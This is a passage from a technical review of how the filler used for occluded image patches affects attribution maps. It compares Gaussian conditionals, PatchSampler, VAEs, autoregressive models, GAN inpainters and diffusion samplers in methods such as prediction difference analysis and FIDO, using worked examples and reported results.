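Because the covariance is fixed, the filler varies as much in a clear sky as among feathers. Suppose half of all patches are smooth, and a hidden pixel in them has a standard deviation of 2 gray levels given the frame. The other half are textured, with a standard deviation of 30. A single normal fitted to both has a standard deviation of about 21, the square root of the average variance. Its samples add visible noise to the sky, where a good model would continue the blue, and vary too little among the feathers. If this noise changes the classifier's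 output, the sky gets a higher score than it should.

The Gaussian conditional also has difficulty with sharp edges. Its mean is a weighted sum of the visible values with fixed weights, so a horizon that continues on both sides of the gap tends to blur in the middle, and adding noise doesn't restore the line.

A normal distribution also has only one peak. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the fitted normal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 38 per cent of its samples fall within 0.5 of zero, values the pixel never takes. The same problem arises with the two stripe patterns on the zebra's flank.

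The small frame is also a limit, because it contains only 96 of the image's 50,176 pixels. From so few pixels, even a perfect model of small patches could rarely detect that the gap is in the middle of a face, let alone restore an eye.

### How the released code fits the normal

Later papers describe the fitting differently. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, write that the mean and variance come from the pixels of the frame. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, write that the parameters come from patches around the occluded region. Either method would produce a different filler. A normal distribution fitted to the frame alone would have the advantage of varying little in the sky and a lot among feathers. But if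 it used only an overall mean and variance, it would ignore how the pixels are arranged. A frame that is dark on the left and bright on the right would give the same mixture everywhere in the gap.

Zintgraf's released code, *DeepVis PredDiff*, fits the normal once, to about 20,000 patches from random positions in all the images in a folder, and saves the result to disk. It uses the surroundings in the image being explained only as v in the formula for the conditional mean. This agrees with the 2016 paper, which mentions around 25,000 patches from ImageNet.

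Zintgraf and colleagues (2016) describe one normal distribution over all 588 values, but the code uses a separate one for each colour channel and, within each channel, samples 100 values given the other 96. Red, green and blue usually rise and fall together in photographs, so sampling them independently will put coloured blotches in the filler for a gray wall. The code also omits the channel from the names of the files that store the conditional matrices, so it reuses the first channel's matrices for the second and third. This probably matters little, since the three channels have similar statistics.

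The folder supplied with the code contains only three photographs. Unless users add more, the normal distribution will describe little beyond those three. The marginal filler takes its patches from the first ten images in the same folder, so it would have only three samples, and one of them could be the original content.

### The ostrich and the saxophone

Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal and conditional fillers on photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone that the convolutional network GoogLeNet classified correctly. In their maps, red marks evidence for the class and blue marks evidence against it. With the conditional filler, the coloured areas concentrate more closely around the object. The marginal filler also gives high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, as in the saxophone image. The 2016 version reports that conditional maps are generally sharper,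 based on examples from three networks. In both versions, they used only the conditional filler for their remaining experiments.

Since the marginal filler was patches from other photographs and not gray, the maps don't show how conditional sampling compares with ordinary occlusion.

The comparison also changes two things at once. A patch from another photograph doesn't depend on its new surroundings, but it also has real texture and sharp edges, which Gaussian samples lack. Sampling from the same Gaussian without conditioning on the surrounding pixels would be a cleaner control. *DeepVis PredDiff* contains a branch for this, but a misspelled variable name would stop it from running.

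Two pairs of maps are enough to show that the filler changes the result, but too few to show how large the effect usually is. Predictable pixels get lower scores with the conditional filler, as the theory predicts. More pairs wouldn't establish that the conditional maps are more accurate, because nobody knows independently which pixels GoogLeNet uses. People tend to prefer a map that stays on the object, but a classifier may rely on the background. In another example from the same paper, AlexNet, an older and simpler network, seems to use the sky to recognize a balloon. If so, a map that left out the sky would be wrong.

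Zintgraf and colleagues say they chose the images from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and call them quite representative. Their appendix adds 34 randomly selected images, which are a useful check on the method in general. But they compare the conditional maps there with gradient-based maps, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, not with marginal maps.

### Patch size

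The authors also varied the patch width k on AlexNet while keeping the frame two pixels wide. They were surprised to find that removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect. However, single-pixel maps make it hard to interpret which pixels count for the class and which count against it. Larger patches give smoother maps that are easier to interpret, until the maps become blurry. The authors chose k = 10 as a compromise.

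In the 2016 version, the top 5 per cent of pixels in the single-pixel maps trace the outlines of objects, while gradient maps concentrate on the objects themselves. This fits the rule that a pixel needs to be both relevant and hard to predict, since pixels on an outline are often hard to predict from their neighbours. It isn't strong evidence for the rule, because the early layers of these networks respond to edges anyway.

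Changing k also affects how much the filler depends on the surroundings. One hidden pixel has 24 visible pixels around it when k = 1. When k = 10, 100 hidden pixels have only 96 visible ones around them, and the middle pixels are at least five pixels from the frame. When k = 20, 400 hidden pixels would have 176. The frame therefore predicts the middle of a large patch poorly, and the samples there come close to an unconditional draw from the normal. So when a score rises with patch size, the cause may be the larger area removed, the weaker conditioning, or both.

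### Superpixels and background colours

Several later methods still averaged over fillers but replaced the square patches with superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour. *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation* (Wei, Chang and colleagues, 2018) divides each image into 200 superpixels. The method fills a superpixel with a single colour drawn from a 512-bin histogram of the same image's colours, picking each bin with a probability equal to its share of the pixels. It repeats this ten times for each superpixel, which makes 2,000 runs per image.

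This filler adapts to the image but not to the position within it. In a picture of a red bird against the sky, a superpixel on the bird and one in the sky are equally likely to be filled with blue. On photographs of a vulture and a mousetrap, maps made with completely random colours highlighted most of the sky and much of the ground. Wei and colleagues considered the maps made with colours from the histogram more consistent and informative, though this is again a comparison by eye on two images. A flat colour also leaves the outline of the superpixel visible, which can preserve some information about shape.

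Seo and colleagues assume that regions at the edge of a photograph mostly belong to the background. They compute the mean colour of each edge region, find the largest cluster of similar colours, and centre a normal distribution with a fixed variance on it. They then divide the image into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 superpixels in turn, replace each superpixel with pixels drawn from that distribution, and average the five resulting maps. This takes only 62 runs because they draw one sample per superpixel.

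In the main example, replacing a Samoyed dog lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63 to 0.01 per cent, while replacing a second dog or the grass had little effect. The result for the dog is convincing, but the result for the grass is weaker, because if the filler is the colour of grass, a classifier that relied on a green background would still have one. Background filler is suited to testing objects, but it tends to give the background itself a low score whether or not the classifier relies on it.

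### Video and the first-order shortcut

For video, Uchiyama and colleagues move the mask from frame to frame so that it follows the moving object. Repeated sampling would be expensive, so they approximate the classifier by a linear function around the original clip. The score then becomes

score = sum over removed pixels of gradient × (original value − mean of the filler).

This is the formula for a linear classifier from the previous section, with the gradient in place of the weight. It depends on the filler's mean but not its spread, so one forward and one backward pass through the network replace all the sampling. The approximation assumes that the mask changes the input only slightly, and it ignores any difference between the average output and the output for the average filler.

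Uchiyama and colleagues compared the conditional mean with a constant value as the filler on UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions. For one of two networks, the conditional mean raised the hit rate, which measures how often the highest-scoring spot falls on or near the person, from 0.489 to 0.622. But it slightly worsened the deletion metric, from 0.244 to 0.258. This metric is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance, and lower is better. When the researchers kept only the contributions that lowered the output, the conditional mean improved both measures, the hit rate from 0.547 to 0.763 and the deletion metric from 0.224 to 0.193. The benefit of the conditional mean thus depended on which contributions they kept.

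### Gu and Tresp's objection

*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) criticizes removing one patch at a time. In its example, the probability of a class is the largest of three pixel values, and the image is (1, 1, 0). The probability stays at 1 when any single pixel is unknown, so all three pixels score 0, although the first two both support the class. The paper calls this saturation, and it is the same problem as in the earlier example of the dog's two eyes.

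To show that it happens in practice, they took a photograph of two zebras and removed a head or part of a body. Across five networks, the probability of "zebra" never changed by more than 0.01, and sometimes it rose. They clipped the parts out or replaced them with noise instead of using the Gaussian conditional. This hardly weakens the argument, because a better filler would tend to restore more of the zebra.

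Part of the effect comes from how Gu and Tresp measure the change. They subtract probabilities, and for the network VGG16 the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 without the head, a difference of only 0.0004. But the odds fell about fivefold, which is 2.3 units of weight of evidence, or roughly 0.5 after the correction for extreme probabilities. For AlexNet, the probability was unchanged to four decimal places.

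Their alternative, contextual PDA, crops each patch, enlarges it to the full input size and classifies it alone. The method treats the drop from the original probability as the relevance of everything outside the patch and divides it equally among the other patches. In the three-pixel example, this gives the desired scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method therefore ranks patches by their probabilities when classified alone. In terms of Shapley values, contextual PDA measures what a patch contributes when it is added first, whereas ordinary PDA measures what it contributes when it is added last.

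Contextual PDA therefore has the opposite weakness. If the output is x₁x₂ and the image is (1, 1, 1), no pixel produces any output by itself, and the method gives all three a score of 1, including the third, which the output doesn't depend on. The method also avoids having to choose a filler only by assuming that the classifier can recognize enlarged fragments. Gu and Tresp call it unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits.

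### The case for richer models

Zintgraf and colleagues called their normal distribution simple and expected more sophisticated generative models to give better results, because these would downweight predictable pixels even further. A model that sees the rest of a face could restore a missing eye from the other one, so the eye's score would fall even if the classifier depended on it. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the analyst wants to know. They also expected such models to require significantly more computation. Drawing a sample from the Gaussian takes a few small matrix multiplications, whereas a neural sampler would have to generate each of the 462,250 fillers for a full map.

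## Generative models as conditional samplers

A neural network can use more of the image than the narrow frame that the Gaussian conditional uses, and it can adapt its predictions to what the frame contains. But different types of network produce fillers in different ways, and few sample exactly from the distribution in the averaging formula.

### PatchSampler and the Gaussian

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest test of a Gaussian conditional against a neural one. Yi, Kim and colleagues trained a network called PatchSampler on the ImageNet training photographs. It predicts an 8 by 8 patch from the other 512 pixels in the 24 by 24 square around it, compared with 96 pixels in Zintgraf's usual frame. For each hidden pixel and colour channel, the network outputs a probability for each of the 256 brightness levels.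 Unlike the Gaussian, this distribution can have several peaks, and its width can depend on the surroundings.

Yi's team used a photograph of a bird to show how a Gaussian filler can mislead. The network VGG19 classified the photograph as a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the background with Gaussian samples lowered the probability to 0.16, while replacing part of the bird lowered it only to 0.19. The weight of evidence was therefore 2.0 for the background and 1.7 for the bird. With PatchSampler, replacing the background made little difference, and the map concentrated on the bird.

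Yi and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian samples lowered the probability because they looked unnatural, not because the background was important. This is plausible, but the example can't prove it. Even if VGG19 relied on typical ptarmigan habitat, a good conditional filler would replace the background with similar habitat, and the background would still score close to zero.

The deletion metric for this image was 0.002 with PatchSampler and 0.007 with the Gaussian (lower is better). If the area is measured over the fraction of pixels removed, a score of 0.007 would result if the probability stayed at 0.44 for the first 1.6 per cent of the pixels and then dropped to zero. For 0.002, the drop would come after 0.5 per cent. So with either map, removing a small fraction of the pixels, starting with the highest ranked, is enough to destroy the prediction.

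The same ordering held on average over 5,000 random ImageNet test images. PatchSampler gave a lower deletion score than the Gaussian, and than filling the patch with black, noise or its mean colour, whether the metric replaced pixels with gray or used an inpainter to fill them in. Its altered images were also more realistic, with a much lower Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of a set of images differ from those of real ones.

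These averages are better evidence than the ptarmigan example because only the filler changed, while the classifier and scoring formula stayed the same. But PatchSampler uses a larger surrounding area than the Gaussian as well as a different type of model. Fitting a Gaussian to 24 by 24 patches would show how much of the gain comes from the larger area. Each patch would have 1,728 values, and the covariance matrix would have about 3 million entries, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. The comparison also depends on how well the Gaussian was fitted. Yi's team used Zintgraf's released code, which comes with only three photographs, and they don't say how many they added.

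### Pixels that don't agree with each other

PatchSampler outputs a separate distribution for each pixel, and the paper describes no step that would coordinate the draws. In the earlier zebra example, the flank has two opposite stripe patterns, so each pixel is black with probability ½. PatchSampler can represent that probability exactly, but drawing 64 pixels independently gives black and white speckle, and the chance of getting one of the two real patterns is 1 in 2⁶³. A Gaussian would at least keep neighbouring pixels similar.

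The problem arises only when the surrounding pixels allow more than one plausible filler. In most photographs the visible stripes show how the pattern continues, and the gap is only 8 by 8 pixels. This may be why PatchSampler's fillers look realistic despite the independent draws.

Sampling pixels independently may also explain why the paper needed so few samples. Maps made with up to 128 samples per patch looked the same as maps made with 1,024, so the authors settled on eight, and they report that even two give almost identical maps. When pixels vary independently, their variations largely cancel out over a patch, so the classifier's output is much the same for every sample. A sampler that drew whole stripe patterns would vary more between draws, so it would probably need more samples.

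### Pointwise mutual information and information gain

Yi and colleagues also changed how the score compares the two predictions. Instead of the weight of evidence they use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares probabilities where the weight of evidence compares odds:

PMI of region i for class c = log₂ [ p(c | x) / p(c | x∖i) ].

In the earlier example of the dog's ear, the probability was 0.9 on the original image and averaged 0.8 with the conditional filler. The PMI is log₂(0.9/0.8) = 0.17 bits, while the weight of evidence was 1.17 bits. The two scores differ most when the probability is close to 1. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 gives a PMI of 0.014 bits and a weight of evidence of 6.7 bits. The scores nearly agree for improbable classes.

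The sign of the PMI has the same meaning as the sign of the weight of evidence. VGG19 misclassified a photograph of an ox as a hartebeest, an African antelope. The PMI map for "ox" showed the face as evidence for the class and the horns as evidence against it. All hartebeests in the ImageNet training set have horns, but not all oxen do.

Information gain combines all the classes into one score by averaging their PMI, weighted by the classifier's original probabilities. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the region. Suppose the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average probabilities with a region removed are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45. The PMI values are 1, 0 and −1.17, and the information gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 1.17 = 0.27 bits. Information gain is never negative, so it shows where the classifier gets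 its information but not which class the region supports. This is useful when no class dominates. For one photograph, VGG19's top three classes were zucchini at 0.20, slug at 0.18 and acorn at 0.14, and the information gain map highlighted a plant at the bottom of the picture. A single run of the classifier returns probabilities for every class, so this map takes almost no extra computation.

### Coordinating the pixels with a hidden code

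A variational autoencoder (VAE) coordinates pixels by generating them all from a short list of numbers called a latent code. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a distribution over codes, and another, the decoder, turns a code back into an image. For the zebra, the code could determine the stripe pattern, and the decoder would fill in all 64 pixels to match.

An ordinary VAE generates whole images from scratch. Zhang, Fang and Yu (2024) point out in *Unleashing the Potential of Diffusion Models for Incomplete Data Imputation* that neither VAEs nor GANs naturally sample the missing part of a given image. VAEAC (VAE with arbitrary conditioning), a 2019 variant, solves this by adding a second encoder that receives only the visible pixels and the mask. This encoder is trained to produce codes that match those from the encoder that receives the full image. To fill a gap, VAEAC draws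 a code from the second encoder and decodes it, so another draw can fill the gap differently.

The resulting distribution is a mixture of many simple ones, one for each code. Given the code, the decoder usually still treats the pixels as independent, so detail that the code doesn't capture comes out as noise, or as blur if the user keeps only the decoder's mean.

### One pixel at a time

Autoregressive models avoid the independence problem by drawing the pixels in sequence. Any joint distribution is a product of conditional ones, so

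p(hidden pixels | visible pixels) = product over hidden pixels of p(xᵢ | pixels already drawn, visible pixels).

The first pixel on the zebra's flank is black or white with equal probability, and each later pixel follows the pattern the first one started.

The standard model of this kind, PixelCNN, works row by row and can use only the pixels above and to the left. This suits generation from scratch, but when the gap is in the left eye of a face, the model cannot use the right eye. Dupont and Suresha (2019), in *Probabilistic Semantic Inpainting with Pixel Constrained CNNs*, added a second network that takes all the visible pixels and the mask as input, and summed the two networks' outputs before converting them to probabilities. At first the combined model did not make full use of the second network, probably because a pixel is so easy to predict from its immediate neighbours, so they added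 a term to the training objective that rewards the second network for predicting the pixels by itself.

Dupont and Suresha trained the model on faces of only 32 by 32 pixels with 32 colours. From the same partly hidden face, it produced men and women with different hair, eyes and skin. When one eye was hidden, the generated eye usually matched the visible one, though the model occasionally paired a blue eye with a dark one. On 100 faces, the samples differed from the originals by 19.8 per cent on average, compared with 31.4 per cent for a GAN-based inpainter. However, they warn that a plausible completion may be far from the original, so this measure is weak evidence of whether the distribution is right.

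An autoregressive model samples exactly from its own conditional distribution, apart from the errors of the trained network. It requires a separate run of the network for every hidden pixel.

### One good answer from a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Early attribution work most often used the inpainter DeepFill (Yu et al., 2018), which many papers call the contextual-attention GAN. Its first network fills the gap roughly. Its second refines the result, comparing features inside the gap with those of visible patches and taking texture from the best matches. Because the discriminator penalizes blur, the filler tends to be sharp, with edges that continue across the gap.

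DeepFill always fills a given masked image the same way. Yi and colleagues object that using it, as the mask-search method FIDO does, involves no averaging over possible fillers. In the formula, DeepFill puts all the probability on one filler, as a gray fill does, but it chooses that filler to suit the image.

In the dog's ear example, the correct distribution was fur with probability 0.8 and grass with probability 0.2, which gave a weight of evidence of 1.17. A deterministic inpainter cannot produce this score. If it always fills in fur, the classifier's probability stays at 0.9 and the score is 0, and if it always fills in grass, the probability falls to 0.4 and the score is 3.75.

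In practice the loss from not sampling seems smaller. When Yi's team replaced PatchSampler with DeepFill, the deletion scores rose only slightly. They attribute the rise to the lack of sampling, but DeepFill also uses the whole image and has a different architecture. Often only a narrow range of content fits an 8 by 8 gap, and then a single good fill comes close to the average.

Dupont and Suresha tried using a GAN differently, by searching for a latent code whose image matches the visible pixels. Different starting points for the search give different fillers, but in their comparison this method produced less varied faces than the autoregressive model and often failed to match the visible part.

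### Evidence on one filler against many

*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of one filler with many. It uses the statistical terms single imputation, for a deterministic filler, and multiple imputation, for random draws. Unlike PDA, the method trains a selector network to pick a small share of the input that is enough for the prediction, together with a classifier that learns from the selected part with the rest filled in.

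Training the selector and classifier together lets the selector encode the class in the shape of the mask, for example by keeping pixels at the top for one class and at the bottom for another. Random plausible fillers make the mask harder for the classifier to recognize than a constant filler does.

To catch this, Senetaire and colleagues placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of clothing, in random order, and made the task to classify only the digit. Any pixel selected from the clothing panel is therefore a mistake. They estimated that the digit needs around 10 per cent of the pixels. When the selector kept about that many, it selected fewer clothing pixels with multiple imputation than with zero filling, and accuracy was similar. Multiple imputation also did better in most of their tests on simulated data with 11 features. In those tests, the results with a constant filler depended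 on the constant and were much worse when it was outside the range from −1 to 1.

The advantage disappeared on photographs of faces, where the task was to detect a smile and a box around the mouth served as the correct region. Random fillers from VAEAC and from the marginal distribution both performed about the same as a constant filler.

The simulated features were independent, so their conditional and marginal distributions were identical. That result therefore supports random fillers over constant ones but provides no evidence about conditional sampling. In all these experiments, the classifier also learned from filled-in inputs, which should make it less sensitive to odd fillers than an ordinary pretrained network. For PDA on photographs, the main argument for drawing many samples is still the formula.

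### How diffusion models fill a gap

Diffusion models produce sharp images and also give a different result on each draw. Training takes real images, adds random noise, and teaches a network to predict the noise. After t steps of adding noise, an image is

noisy image = √ᾱₜ × original + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × noise,

where ᾱₜ falls from 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the last step. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, and at every step it removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.

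*RePaint* (2022) adapts an ordinary diffusion model to inpainting without retraining it. To go from noise level t to the slightly lower level t − 1, the algorithm does the following:

1. Take the original image and add fresh noise to bring it to level t − 1.
2. Run the network on the current noisy image and remove enough noise to reach level t − 1.
3. Merge the two. The visible pixels come from the noisy original, and the hidden ones from the denoised image.
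4. Add noise to the merged image to return it to level t, and repeat steps 1 to 3, usually for ten rounds in all. Then move on to the next level.

In the last step the algorithm adds no noise to the original, so the visible pixels return to their exact values. The repetition in step 4 lets the algorithm adjust the hidden part to its surroundings. Without it, the two parts of the merged image may not fit together.

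Zhang and colleagues use the same merging without the repetition to fill gaps in tabular data, and state a theorem that it samples exactly from the model's conditional distribution. The two-pixel example is a counterexample. Suppose the pixels have a correlation of 0.8, the visible one is 1, the network is perfect and the steps are very small. The correct filler has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36, but solving the equations for the merging procedure gives mean 0.5 and variance 0.49. For the classifier f = x₁ at (1, 1), the score would be 0.5 instead of 0.2.

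The error arises because the network treats the visible pixel as a noisy measurement at every step and gives it too little weight, even though its value is known exactly. With RePaint's ten rounds per level, the same calculation gives a mean of about 0.77 and a variance of 0.37, and with more rounds both converge to the correct values. The repetition therefore tidies up the border and also brings the filler close to the right distribution, but it requires ten times as many network runs.

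Other samplers impose the visible pixels differently. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) compares RePaint with three of them on images from a particle detector. One, DDNM, overwrites the visible part of the network's estimate of the clean image before each step. Another follows a gradient that reduces the mismatch with the visible pixels.

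Their test of the samplers would also suit attribution. They generate 1,000 images with the diffusion model itself, hide a square in each, and draw 50 fillers for it. If the sampler is exact, the true content should be statistically indistinguishable from the fillers. Measures of similarity to the original can't replace this test, because two samplers can be equally close to the original on average but differ in how much their fillers vary. That variation affects an attribution score whenever the classifier is nonlinear.

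### When the model puts the eye back

A strong inpainter can restore the part that the analyst meant to remove, such as one of a dog's eyes when the other is visible. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with an eye in the gap and 0.3 with plain fur, the choice of fill changes the probability by 0.6.

| How often the filler contains an eye | Averaged probability | Weight of evidence |
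|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.30 | 4.39 |
| Half the time | 0.60 | 2.58 |
| 95 per cent of the time | 0.87 | 0.43 |

The classifier depends equally on the eye in every row of the table. The Gaussian conditional belongs near the top because it can't generate an eye, and a good diffusion model belongs at the bottom. Similarly, the wheel that mattered most in Zeiler and Fergus's car photograph would probably have a low score if an inpainter generated a new wheel under the visible bodywork.

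To find out whether the classifier uses wheels at all, an analyst needs to fill the masked region with something other than wheels, or mask enough of the image that nothing still visible implies them.

The shape of the mask, as well as its area, affects how much information about the hidden pixels remains. In one simple model, neighbouring pixels in a row have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation falls off geometrically with distance. If every second pixel is hidden, each hidden pixel has a conditional standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 1 when nothing is visible. In the middle of an unbroken gap of 19 pixels, it is 0.69. Scattered removal therefore leaves most of the information in place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) gives an example in which a diffusion model was used to score attribution maps. One attribution method had selected random pixels and another a more structured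 set, but the diffusion model rebuilt the same content from what remained of each image, and the two methods received identical deletion scores.

Very large masks cause a different problem, because they leave the model room to add new objects. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the highest-ranked patches with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts, to test whether the classifier switches to its second choice of class. The method stops at half the image because, beyond that, Stable Diffusion often introduces the second class by adding another object. The text prompt also changes the distribution, since the filler then depends on the prompt as well as the visible pixels, while the averaging formula conditions only on the visible pixels.

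PatchSampler is less likely to restore a whole part, such as an eye, because its 24 by 24 window rarely includes the other eye. The small window makes it a worse model of the image but gives large parts a better chance of a high score.

### Recent work with diffusion models

A sampler can also avoid restoration by steering away from the original class. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining classifiers that take an image and a text together. The method generates several candidate edits of the image with a diffusion model and, during denoising, favours those that lower the probability of the predicted class. It then measures how the prediction changes when it puts back the original image or text.

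The edits accurately located a misleading mark that the researchers had planted in some of the test images. The overlap between the edited region and the mark, divided by their combined area, was 0.97 on synthetic digits and 0.84 on chest X-rays. But the fillers are deliberately untypical, and Hasić and colleagues do not claim to sample the conditional distribution exactly. For the dog's ear, multiplying each filler's probability by one minus the classifier's output raises the share of grass from 20 to 60 per cent. The averaged probability falls to 0.6, and the weight of evidence rises from 1.17 to 2.58. The analyst learns what could change the prediction, rather than what the region contributed under ordinary conditions.

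None of these papers compares a diffusion filler with the Gaussian conditional on photographs, and a short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no other paper that does. The nearest comparison is in *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), where Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane simulated human motion from known distributions. This let them calculate the correct conditional Shapley values and measure each filler's error. They tested a Gaussian conditional, VAEAC, and a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model. The table gives the error, defined as one minus the correlation with the correct values, when the features are windows of time.

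| Filler | Gaussian data | Skeleton data | Heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian conditional | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| VAEAC | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Flow matching | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Exact conditional sampler | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The Gaussian beat the flow-matching model on all three datasets, and again when the features were joints or combinations of joints and windows. Papillon and colleagues conclude that generative fillers help only when their conditional models are accurate, and that a closed-form conditional is as good as a learned one if it describes the data correctly. However, the skeleton data are also Gaussian, so only the heavy-tailed dataset tests the Gaussian on data it doesn't fit. Photographs depart from a normal distribution in many more ways than that dataset does.

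Oddly, VAEAC also beat the exact sampler, probably because of how the benchmark defines the correct answer. The benchmark runs the classifier once on the average filler, instead of averaging the outputs over many fillers, and it allows each random method only five draws to estimate the average filler. A sampler whose draws vary too little comes closer to that average and scores better. For the zebra's flank, the same rule would favour flat gray over either of the real stripe patterns.

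## Experiments that change only the filler

To measure how a filler affects an attribution map, an experimenter has to keep the classifier, the images and the procedure for choosing masks the same, and change only the content of the gap. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, did this with six fillers and scored the maps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, ran three existing attribution methods, each with its usual filler and with an inpainter. Both studies used DeepFill as the inpainter, a GAN that always fills a given masked image the same way. Both therefore compare one plausible filler with one implausible filler, and don't test the average over many plausible fillers that PDA requires.

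### How FIDO searches for a mask

PDA removes one patch at a time, so it can miss parts of an object that duplicate each other. FIDO, the method of Chang and colleagues, searches over masks for the whole image instead. Its attribution map is a grid of probabilities, all starting at 0.5. The algorithm repeats four steps 300 times:

1. Draw a batch of random masks, using the grid's probabilities to decide which pixels to keep.
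2. Fill the removed pixels in each masked image.
3. Run the classifier on the results and compute the log-odds of the class.
4. Change the probabilities slightly in the direction that improves the objective.

A random choice between keeping and removing a pixel has no gradient, so the last step uses a smooth approximation of that choice. To avoid speckled maps, FIDO uses a coarse 56 by 56 grid, enlarges it to the size of the image, and penalizes differences between neighbouring cells.

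The objective comes in two forms, both from a 2017 paper by Dabkowski and Gal. Deletion looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Preservation looks for the smallest region that is enough to sustain it. FIDO minimizes one of these:

deletion loss = average log-odds of the class + λ × number of pixels removed

preservation loss = −(average log-odds of the class) + λ × number of pixels kept.

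With λ = 0.001, the usual setting, keeping another 1,000 pixels pays off under preservation only if it raises the log-odds by at least 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. (The formulas printed in the paper have the two size penalties the other way round, which would make removing the whole image the best deletion mask. The versions here follow the paper's description in words.)

Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts in the deletion maps than in the preservation maps, especially with the mean colour as filler. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because a deletion mask succeeds if it raises the score of any of the other 999 classes, and small meaningless changes to an image can do that. A preservation mask has to keep the score of one particular class high, which is harder to do by accident. They used preservation for the rest of their experiments.

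### Six fillers on 50,000 images

The table gives the results for ResNet. Lower is better in both score columns.

| Filler | Content of the gap | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average colour of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | Blurred copy of the original | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random | A uniform colour with random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | Mean of the visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window | 46.7% | 0.543 |
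| VAE | Mean output of an image-completion network | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | Output of DeepFill | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Both scores start from the smallest box that contains every pixel with a probability above 0.5. The localization error is the share of images in which this box fails to match a box that people drew around the object. A match requires the overlap to exceed half of the two boxes' combined area. For the saliency metric, the experimenters crop the image to the box, enlarge the crop to full size and classify it. If the box covers a share a of the image and the crop gets a class probability of p, then

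saliency metric = log max(a, 0.05) − log p.

A box covering a quarter of the image scores 0 if the crop gets a probability of 0.25, and about −1.3 if it gets 0.9.

The GAN scores best on the saliency metric and worst on localization error, probably because its maps are small. Suppose a map marks only a bird's head, which takes up a fifth of the box around the whole bird. The overlap is at most a fifth of the combined area, so the image counts as a localization error. But if the classifier recognizes the bird from its head, the small crop gets an excellent saliency score. Chang and colleagues say they did not expect their maps to match the large boxes that people draw.

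A useful baseline is a centred box that covers half the image and is drawn without using the classifier. It has a localization error of 46.9 per cent and a saliency metric of 0.414. Of the six fillers, only the local average has a lower localization error, by 0.2 percentage points, and only the GAN has a better saliency metric. Grad-CAM, a gradient method that needs no filler, has a localization error of 41.9 per cent, lower than any of the six.

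The high localization error of the GAN also depends on the cut-off. Chang and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 0.5 for FIDO but tuned it for the gradient methods. When Agarwal and Nguyen tuned it for FIDO with the GAN, the error was 27.9 per cent. Their images were easier, since a box around the whole image had an error of 39.7 per cent, compared with 59.7 per cent in the original study. FIDO's lead over that box still grew from 2.7 to 11.8 percentage points.

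Under preservation, a strong inpainter can also make a map smaller by filling in part of the object. If DeepFill redraws a bird's body from its head, the head alone is enough to keep the prediction, and the search discards the body. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, and the GAN and VAE restored the correct class far better than the mean, blur and random fillers. A small map therefore shows what the classifier needs when this inpainter fills in the rest of the image, which may be less than it would need otherwise.

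### The artifact measure and the removal test

Chang and colleagues measured artifacts by how much of each map lay outside the box around the object. Across 1,971 images, the maps made with the GAN had the smallest share outside the box. However, this measure counts any use of the background as an error. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted the net around it. Chang and colleagues present this as a success because the net seems to matter to the classifier, but their measure would count the same pixels as an artifact.

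They also removed pixels from 1,533 correctly classified images in order of importance and recorded how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given share. Maps made with the GAN needed the fewest. The same GAN filled the removed pixels, and they concede that the GAN maps may be better adapted to this test. They note that the local average and the VAE also beat the mean, blur and random fillers, although neither shares the GAN's network. That is a fair argument for filling pixels based on their surroundings, but it doesn't show that the GAN is the best way to do so.

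### Does the filler or the search deserve the credit?

An ablation experiment takes a method apart to see which component produces the gain. Chang and colleagues compared FIDO with meaningful perturbation, a 2017 method by Fong and Vedaldi that adjusts one partly transparent mask instead of sampling many masks. The GAN inpainter needs a definite hole to fill, so to use it with the older method, they had to choose a cut-off that determined which pixels in the mask counted as part of the hole.

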